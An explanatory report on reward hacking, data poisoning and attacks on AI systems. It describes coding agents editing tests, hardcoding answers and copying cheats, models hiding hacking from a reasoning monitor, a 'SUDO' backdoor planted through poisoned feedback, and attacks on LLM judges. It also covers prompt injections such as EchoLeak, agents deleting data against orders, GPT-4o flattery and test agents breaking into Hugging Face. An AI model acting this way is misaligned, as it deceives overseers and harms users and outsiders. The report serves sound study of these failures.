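An email assistant might leave deadlines out of its summaries because short summaries scored well in training, and a supplier who noticed this could take advantage of it. Experiments on proxy objectives cover both systems that exploit their own proxies and outsiders who exploit a system's proxy.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an early example of an agent exploiting a proxy objective. Researchers trained the agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

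Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is given for steps along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version of potential-based shaping, the designer gives every position a value, and the agent's reward for each move is the change in value. A boat that circles back to its starting point would then earn nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel out. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for the same targets again on every lap.

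### Rising scores and falling quality

Developers usually have to learn a chatbot's scoring rule from human judgements, whereas the designer of a boat race could write down a better rule. The resulting reward model will contain errors that nobody has listed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when training optimises strongly for such a model's score.

Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a great many human judgements, so the OpenAI researchers replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large model.

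The proxy score kept rising. The true score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. How soon it fell depended on how far the optimised model had moved from the original, which the researchers measured as *d*, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true score then followed

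*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at the start and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2. The true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, is back at its starting level of 0 when *d* is 5, and is negative after that. In general, a developer who goes twice as far as the peak loses everything the optimisation had gained.

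For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher-scoring answers, the formula was

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The decline is gentler with reinforcement learning, and the gains disappear at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. But reinforcement learning can also move the model much further from its starting point. Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a *d* of 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 only raises it to 3.2, because the model never changes. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000.

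Answer length shows why quality starts to fall. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. If the reward model's errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, they would only have slowed the improvement. The decline therefore fits the theoretical cases in which the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors.

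Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The problem was no worse with the larger of the two language models tested. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect on quality as stopping early. The proxy score doesn't show when quality peaks, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

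The experiment used GPT-3 models and took its "true" score from another reward model, so it leaves out the mistakes that human evaluators make. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to hover between the camera and an object. The evaluators rewarded it because it seemed to have grasped the object.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

Developers of coding agents often replace human judgement with automated tests. An agent receives a program and a task, and its reward depends on whether the finished code passes them. The tests are a proxy for working software, and researchers have measured how far current models exploit them.

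One method is to set a task that no honest solution can pass. *Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that alters ordinary coding tasks in this way, so a model can pass only by breaking the intended rules. Frontier models often passed. Some edited the tests, while others wrote code for the specific test cases or redefined the comparison operator, which can make a wrong answer count as correct.

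Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that do have an honest solution. They gave agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the result. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter them, while a hidden test asks for all of these in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so correct software should pass both sets. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

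*Δ* = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The 30 tasks ranged from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. For tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning the software passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

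Krakovna and colleagues warned that a better algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one misses, which suggests that more capable models should cheat more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models. However, their measure also counts failures that involve no cheating. An agent that builds each part of a database correctly but cannot make the parts work together will have a large gap, even if it never tried to game a test. The smaller gaps may mostly reflect better programming, so they do not refute the warning.

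An agent's actions during the task give more direct evidence. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, recorded the commands that models ran on 20 hard problems from large open-source projects such as Linux. Each problem had already been fixed in a later version of the project, but Gui removed every trace of that version and blocked internet access. Nearly all the models tested still looked for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history for the later fix, then its internal storage, and in some cases the rest of the disk.

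These searches were only attempts, since there was nothing to find. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that accidentally left the answer within reach, so that searching for it earned a reward. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it did not vary the models' training. On an ordinary programmer's computer, the same search could reach private files and passwords. A flaw in the training reward can therefore become a security risk even if no outsider tampers with the reward.

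### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that, in *Truthgate*'s summary, reward hacks learned in real production coding environments can generalise to broader misbehaviour. This makes reward hacking harder to contain, because a developer who tolerates a model rigging a few tests may be training it to be less trustworthy at other work.

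Penalising reward hacking may only hide it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, it became part of the proxy, and models under strong optimisation kept hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Inoculation prompting has a different drawback. Clarke and colleagues found that the instruction can itself become a trigger.

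Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or write code that passed it. The agent's instructions forbade the last option, and Vaid counted it as cheating.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from one line, included only in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. After a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the team's shared record, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

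Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the record supplies working code for passing a test that honest solutions fail. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the code in view. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record would remove both, though Vaid does not report testing this.

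Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figure fell to 39%. Cheating also spread from a single planted cheater through networks of 256 agents, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents tested followed the rule. The effect therefore seems to depend largely on what the agent can see at the time. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the experiments did not test other kinds of misconduct.

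The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other experiments in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

### Poisoned human feedback

An outsider can exploit a proxy by corrupting the judgements from which a reward model learns. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a dishonest annotator who writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger word ("SUDO") and receives two answers from the model. The annotator is supposed to choose the more harmless answer but chooses the more harmful one. The aim is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger appears.

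The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger to some conversations in a public Anthropic dataset and swapping the preferred answers. They trained reward models on the result and used them to train chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the smaller size, the results were:

| Share of conversations poisoned | Approximate number | Reward model's accuracy when the trigger is present | Did the backdoor reach the chatbot? |
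|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 1,700 | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 2,100 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the safer answer higher. Below 50%, it usually scores the harmful one higher. Even 212 poisoned conversations (0.5%) lowered accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% however much data the researchers poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

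Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. During reinforcement learning the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator no longer controls the answers or the scores. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree. A second pass of reinforcement learning lowered the amount needed to 3%, as did limiting the attack to one topic, murder. The successful backdoor was unusually general and worked on kinds of request that the attacker had never poisoned.

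The researchers consider 5% impractical for many real attackers. Their set-up also made the attack easier in some ways, because it had no checks on the annotators and used the same prompts to train both the reward model and the chatbot. Filtering out harmful requests would not help, since developers collect such requests on purpose to teach the chatbot to refuse them.

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. In some tests, this attack was more successful with less data. They trained a model on 100 poisoned ratings favouring false financial news, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. The model then chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before the attack. Their method trains the model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. This may explain why so few poisoned ratings were enough, although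 the two experiments also differed in their targets and tests.

Multiple-choice questions made the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about an invented animal or the false news, models trained on up to 5,000 examples went back to their original answers, even with 40% of the examples poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The attack worked better on open-ended coding tasks. With only 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model left out a standard check on a website's identity in 60% of its solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something new. If so, the attack is a greater risk for coding assistants that learn from user ratings than for models used to look up facts.

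### Worthless answers that win high marks

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to rank chatbots, select training data or supply rewards for training. An outsider who can submit an answer to such a judge can exploit it by finding out what it scores too highly, without corrupting its training.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that ignored the question and always returned the same text. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used ranking, GPT-4 compared each submission with another model's answers to 805 instructions. Texts that praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. A text that imitated the layout of the form GPT-4 used for judging won 76.8%, and adding a string of characters found by automated search raised this to 86.5%. The highest verified score for a real model was 57.5%. Zheng and colleagues prepared the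 attack without using the benchmark's instructions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented it.

The worthless text that won contained a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. The judge, GPT-4, apparently mistook these for the answers it had to compare and, since they were identical, defaulted to its bias towards the first. This resembles prompt injection more than a flawed standard of quality.

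Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, exploited the standard itself. Earlier research had found that model judges favour features such as length, lists and a polished tone, sometimes over accuracy. The researchers turned these preferences into eight kinds of edit that change an answer's style but are meant to preserve its meaning. The attack then works in a loop:

1. It picks one of the best versions of the answer found so far.
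2. For each kind of edit, it estimates how much the score would rise and adds a bonus if it has little experience of that edit.
3. A helper model makes the edit with the highest total, and the judge scores the new version.
4. The attack updates its estimates from the change in score and starts again.

The bonus makes the attack try unfamiliar edits before it settles on the ones that work. The attack needs no access to the judge's parameters, and the researchers allowed it only 25 interactions. Against judges that included OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded more than 65% of the time and raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale. Any increase counted as success, so the success rate is less impressive than the size of the gain. Each judge had its own weaknesses, and an attack tuned to one did not readily work on another. The attacker therefore needs to query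 the judge that will make the decision, or one very like it.

Some of the tests used AI models to score scientific papers. A paper that gains a point through style alone can displace a better one, and the same would be true of any ranking in which people compete for places and a model sets the scores.

Both an outsider and a system trained on a proxy can exploit a third weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied "master keys", trivial responses that many LLM judges mark as correct. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model trained on such a judge's marks can discover these responses on its own. It then writes little more than the opening words of a solution, because those words earn the reward. An outsider could submit the same words on purpose.

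The researchers who studied master keys also trained judges that resisted them and stayed accurate on ordinary questions. This is useful against known tricks, but it does not show that the judges would withstand someone searching for new ones, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would.

### Whether a flawed proxy is a security problem

Some security researchers would exclude most of these failures from their field because they think a vulnerability requires an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, leave failures without an attacker out of their taxonomy. There are also practical reasons to exclude them. Fixing a boat that circles a lagoon requires a better reward, which is the game designer's job, and calling every design mistake a vulnerability would overwhelm security teams with problems they cannot fix.

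Yang and colleagues argue that researchers have treated the biases of model judges as mere limitations and overlooked how an attacker could use them. On this view, an adversary can exploit a predictable preference for a measurable signal, whether or not anyone has done so yet. Security engineers already consider a software flaw a vulnerability before anyone has used it in an attack.

The master keys are good evidence for this second view, because a model in training and an outside attacker can exploit the same error. Training against a judge is in effect a long automated search for its weaknesses, and an attacker might be able to use any weakness it finds. But an outsider may not be able to exploit everything that training can, because a model in training may receive thousands of scores, while an outsider may get only one attempt and never see the score.

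An outsider who could place a cheat in the record shared by Vaid's teams could influence the agents that read it, but the influence would depend on the cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

Flaws in a proxy objective should therefore be classed as security problems according to how much influence outsiders have, rather than the kind of error. The boat's reward was a design problem because nobody else could affect its score or profit from the result. A judge's bias towards long answers becomes a security problem once strangers can submit answers and benefit from a high mark. A design problem in a reward model can thus become a security problem when a company opens the model to the public, even if its parameters stay the same.

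Experiments can test whether a model's bias towards a writing style can be exploited in a deployed system. Suppose an online shop ranks products partly by a model's score for their descriptions. With the shop's permission, researchers could take several hundred descriptions and randomly assign half to be rewritten in a style that the model scores too highly. They would rewrite the other half just as heavily, in a style that doesn't affect the score. Neither version would contain instructions to the model, and human readers who did not know the purpose would check that the two groups were equally informative. If the first group rose in the live ranking, and lost that advantage when the shop switched to a scoring model without the bias, the bias must have caused the rise.

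For a chatbot that learns from user ratings, the researchers would randomly choose some harmless false claims and use ordinary accounts to give them high ratings. They would leave similar claims unrated, then compare the two groups after the next scheduled training.

None of the experiments above does all of this. Zheng and colleagues used a real public benchmark and its official judge, but their attack worked by confusing the judge about the text. Yang and colleagues exploited genuine preferences in commercial models, but only in their own tests, which affected no live ranking. Hillel and colleagues trained their own models on simulated ratings. Together, the experiments make it likely that the attack would work in some deployed systems, but they don't measure how many. The company that runs a service is best placed to test it, because it can see the scores, change the scorer and undo the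 damage. An outsider who ran the same test without permission would be carrying out the attack.

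## Attacks and failures recorded in deployed systems

People outside AI companies have attacked deployed systems, some to do damage and others to prove that it could be done. Other systems have failed without an attacker. Records of these events mix criminal attacks, researchers' demonstrations and accidents, which are evidence of different things. A demonstration proves that a real product had a weakness, but not that any criminal used it. If a system fails by accident, that proves it can fail in ordinary use, though an attacker may not be able to cause the failure deliberately.

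### Tay, a chatbot that copied its users

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a young American, on Twitter. It withdrew Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse and deny the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. The users acted with hostile intent, though this was closer to vandalism than to crime. The known harm was the posts and Microsoft's embarrassment.

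Microsoft's chatbot Tay is good evidence that strangers will abuse a system that takes in their words, but weaker evidence of data poisoning, even though people often use it as the standard historical example. Stuart Millar, an engineer at the security company Rapid7, uses it that way in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. Some of Tay's worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, which involves no learning. Microsoft never published enough about Tay's training to show how many of the other posts came from what it had learned from users.

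### Whether anyone backdoored DeepSeek R1

A more recent case has had more influence on policy papers. Banerjee and Aarne state that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. If this is true, one person with no access to the company used public data to backdoor a leading model, an attack that laboratory experiments on pretraining data only simulate.

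Their only source for this is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post from 0DIN, a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI models. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub. The post gives a prompt that tells R1 to research what Pliny writes about freeing AI models and then free itself. R1 dropped its restrictions, reportedly without using the internet. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it must have learned this from the GitHub collection.

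This is a backdoor planted by Pliny only if the collection was in R1's training data, it caused R1 to comply, and Pliny put it there for that purpose. The evidence in the post is the prompt and some messages on X. Figueroa and Pliny do not report searching any training data or comparing R1 with a model that was not trained on the collection. At one point they say only that R1 was trained on the collection "or partially informed by" it.

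DeepSeek plausibly trained on the collection, since developers commonly use public code. But there are two other possible explanations, neither of which would be a backdoor. R1 could have learned who Pliny is, and what a jailbroken answer looks like, from news articles and social media, or its safeguards may have been so weak that any similar role-play would have got past them.

The claim that R1 was offline matters because Pliny used a similar trick on another model at about the same time, and that trick relied on the internet. Pliny said an 11-word prompt made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max use its search tool to find text Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack he would class this as indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories.

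Because DeepSeek published R1's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can test the claim. Researchers could run the model offline and replace Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. If R1 complied just as often, the collection would be an unlikely cause. They could also give R1 the opening lines of files from the collection. If it continued them word for word, that would be good evidence that it had trained on them. The explanation is unproven until someone runs such tests. The jailbreak was a researcher's demonstration, and no harm from it has been reported.

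Mahmood (2026) repeats the claim in a stronger form in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute. Mahmood cites Banerjee and Aarne and presents the claim as proof that data poisoning is more than a theoretical concern. Mahmood adds that DeepSeek's data checks failed to detect the malicious text, although nobody has shown that the text caused anything. The brief also attributes the attack's inspiration to earlier experiments and cites Souly and colleagues among them, but their paper came out in October 2025, eight months after the blog post.

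### Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers who follow it think the articles are meant mainly for web crawlers and search engines, since few people read them. The influence campaign is deliberate but involves no break-in.

A Pravda article can reach a chatbot's answer through a live search or because the developer trained the model on it. Only the second is data poisoning. It is also harder to fix, because a developer can block a website from search results much more easily than it can remove something a model has learned.

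The best-known audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* breaks the results down further: 33.5% of answers repeated a false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

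Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported false claims most often but never cited a Pravda site, so Pravda citations do not explain its errors.

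All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three broad questions, including whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda.

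They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions that would evade safety filters, and for failing to separate claims the chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked answers separately, but nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it sorted the answers without the scoring rules.

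The data-void explanation is compatible with manipulation. A network that publishes on every topic will be most visible on the topics that nobody else covers, so the same pattern would appear if the campaign were working. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an operation aimed at data voids, but they doubt it because the Pravda sites copy material whether or not other media cover the subject.

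The audit also can't show which of the two routes a false answer came from, because each chatbot decided for itself whether to search the web, as it would for an ordinary user (*Additional methodological details appendix*, 2025).

The evidence for the search route is clearer. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions built from known data voids. The study covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general, not only networks such as Pravda. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

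A chatbot may repeat a claim without misleading the reader if it adds that only Russian state media have reported it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. Answers also varied from one attempt to the next. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that GDI says Russia had not taken. Mistral reported no evidence of it in some answers and presented it as settled fact in others.

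GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, but appeared for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to show that the list had no effect, but the result suggests that blocking the original sites may not be enough.

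Other audits produced rates between these extremes. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, describes an audit by the British think tank Demos, which tested five models on 50 claims from a different Russian outlet under EU sanctions. In 16.6% of cases, the model used the outlet's material in a way that could spread the propaganda. OpenAI replied that the OpenAI model Demos tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that chatbots cited Pravda in response to two of 30 queries by journalists at the German broadcaster NDR.

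Averaging these rates wouldn't show how often chatbots spread Russian propaganda, because each rate depends on the questions asked. GDI deliberately chose topics without reliable coverage, and most users seldom ask about Volnoye. None of these audits measured whether anybody believed the answers, so the harm to users is also unknown.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

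DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the openings of articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The model completed, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers filter the data and remove duplicates before training.

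DFRLab couldn't run this test on Pravda itself because most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Reproducing an article also wouldn't prove that a model had adopted its claims. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, which did not test whether planted text makes a model repeat false claims.

There is better evidence that propaganda in training data can shift the opinions a model expresses. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training set matched text scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They then trained an open model further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also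 gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with training on similar text but does not by itself prove the cause.

China's state media write for Chinese readers, and their text reaches training sets because there is so much of it, so nobody had to plant this flaw in the data. This makes it more plausible that Pravda's text also reaches models through training, but researchers have so far confirmed only that it reaches them through search.

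### Instructions hidden in emails, documents and papers

An attacker can try to control an AI assistant by putting instructions in text the assistant will read. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw that allowed this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it and disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private files and produce an answer that sent some of the files' contents to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

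EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers. Outsiders can't verify this, because only Microsoft and its customers have the records. The demonstration still showed that the weakness existed in a widely used product with its defences in place, which testing a model alone could not have shown.

GeminiJack was a similar attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. Noma Security showed that instructions placed in a shared document or calendar entry could make the assistant send out company data when an employee's search retrieved that document or entry. Google responded by separating the assistant from one of its search products, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a summary of a Center for Internet Security report. This changed the software around the model, much like the designs that limit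 what a deceived model can do.

The same summary describes a demonstrated attack on a coding assistant in Google's Antigravity, a tool for writing software. Instructions hidden in a page of technical documentation made the assistant send code and details of access keys to an outside address. The tool's list of approved destinations should have prevented this, but by default it included the service that received the data.

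Hidden instructions have also appeared in scientific papers. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported finding them in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny text, told any AI model reading the paper to give it a positive review. Unlike the demonstrations against Microsoft and Google, most of these seem to have been real attempts to get better reviews, though breaking academic rules is not necessarily a crime. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules.

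*Nikkei Asia* found instructions hidden in the papers but did not show that they worked. Showing harm would require knowing which reviewers had pasted the papers into a chatbot and whether the scores would have been lower without the hidden text. Journals and conferences rarely publish this information.

Many assistants now keep notes from one conversation for use in the next. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to store a false fact or a hidden instruction, which it may act on weeks later. A stranger's message might make the email assistant remember a false bank account for a supplier, for example. The user could then pay the wrong account the following month, even after deleting the message.

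In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that researchers have done most of the demonstrations of memory poisoning and that attackers do not yet use it widely. He added that an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to find. Victims may therefore not have noticed attacks, which makes the lack of known criminal cases harder to interpret.

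### Amazon's coding assistant and two accidents

The Amazon Q case of July 2025 comes closest to a criminal attack. Someone added an unauthorized prompt to an official update of the Amazon Q extension, which gives programmers an AI agent in their code editor. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files, shut down their servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and remove their data from the cloud. AWS released a corrected version two days after the update.

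AWS said that an error in the malicious code had stopped it from running, and that no customer had lost anything. The intruder told the news site *404 Media* that the code was deliberately defective and was meant to expose Amazon's poor security. Nobody has independently confirmed this motive, and adding destructive commands to other people's software without permission is an attack whatever the motive.

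The intruder got into the product through an ordinary failure to protect its source code, and needed the model only at the end, to carry out the instructions. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's instructions from the text of an email might have followed the intruder's prompt, because the prompt arrived as part of the product's own software. Training against prompt injection would not have fixed this, but requiring the user to approve every deletion could have helped.

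Agents have also deleted data with no attacker involved. Mahmood describes two cases. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a live database after its user had explicitly told it not to. In the other, an agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. It ignored her attempts to stop it, and she said she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

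Both were accidents, and the Replit one caused real harm. They show that an agent with broad permissions may disregard a direct order from its user. Neither account identifies the cause, so it is unclear whether an attacker could find wording to trigger the failure. The cases still matter for security because an agent with enough permissions to delete a database by mistake can also delete it for someone who has deceived it.

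### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations. The failure was accidental, and it is a clear public example of a flawed proxy objective in a popular product.

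OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users gave to answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well in the company's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

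The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same signal as the training. If people like flattery, a model that flatters them will score well both on a reward based on their ratings and in a trial that asks which version they prefer. OpenAI needed a measure of quality that did not depend on what users enjoyed in the moment.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment in which it removed only the new reward from the update, so its explanation rests on its own judgement. Users posted examples in which the model encouraged dangerous decisions, but nobody has measured how many people followed such advice. There is also no evidence that anyone rated answers dishonestly to cause the flattery. The case does confirm that ratings from ordinary users have shaped a major commercial model, and Hillel and colleagues exploited the same channel in their simulated attack.

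### The break-in at Hugging Face

A proxy objective contributed to a more serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

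OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also examined why the agents did it and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to find the answers. An agent with this information may be able to raise its score without getting better at the task. Laboratory agents do something similar on a smaller scale when they search a disk for a hidden solution or edit the tests that grade their code.

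The conclusion about motive is less certain than the numbers. Investigators have to infer motive from what the agents did and wrote, and experiments have shown that a model's written reasoning can conceal what it is doing. METR's finding also does not show which part of the agents' training produced the behaviour. Controlled experiments with different scorers and training would be needed to find out whether an agent with no score to gain would have attacked anyone.

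The attack was an accident in that no person ordered it, but it was still a real intrusion for Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The incident suggests that a flawed proxy can endanger outsiders who have no influence over it. Hugging Face had no influence over OpenAI's scorer, but the agents attacked it because they could reach its computers. The danger of a flawed proxy therefore depends on what the system can reach, as well as on whether outsiders can influence the proxy.

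### What incident records can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an attack or failure can happen outside a laboratory. EchoLeak showed that a hidden instruction can get past the defences of a major product, and the Hugging Face incident showed that agents under test can attack a company unconnected to the test. Engineers can also study such cases to see how several small failures combined.

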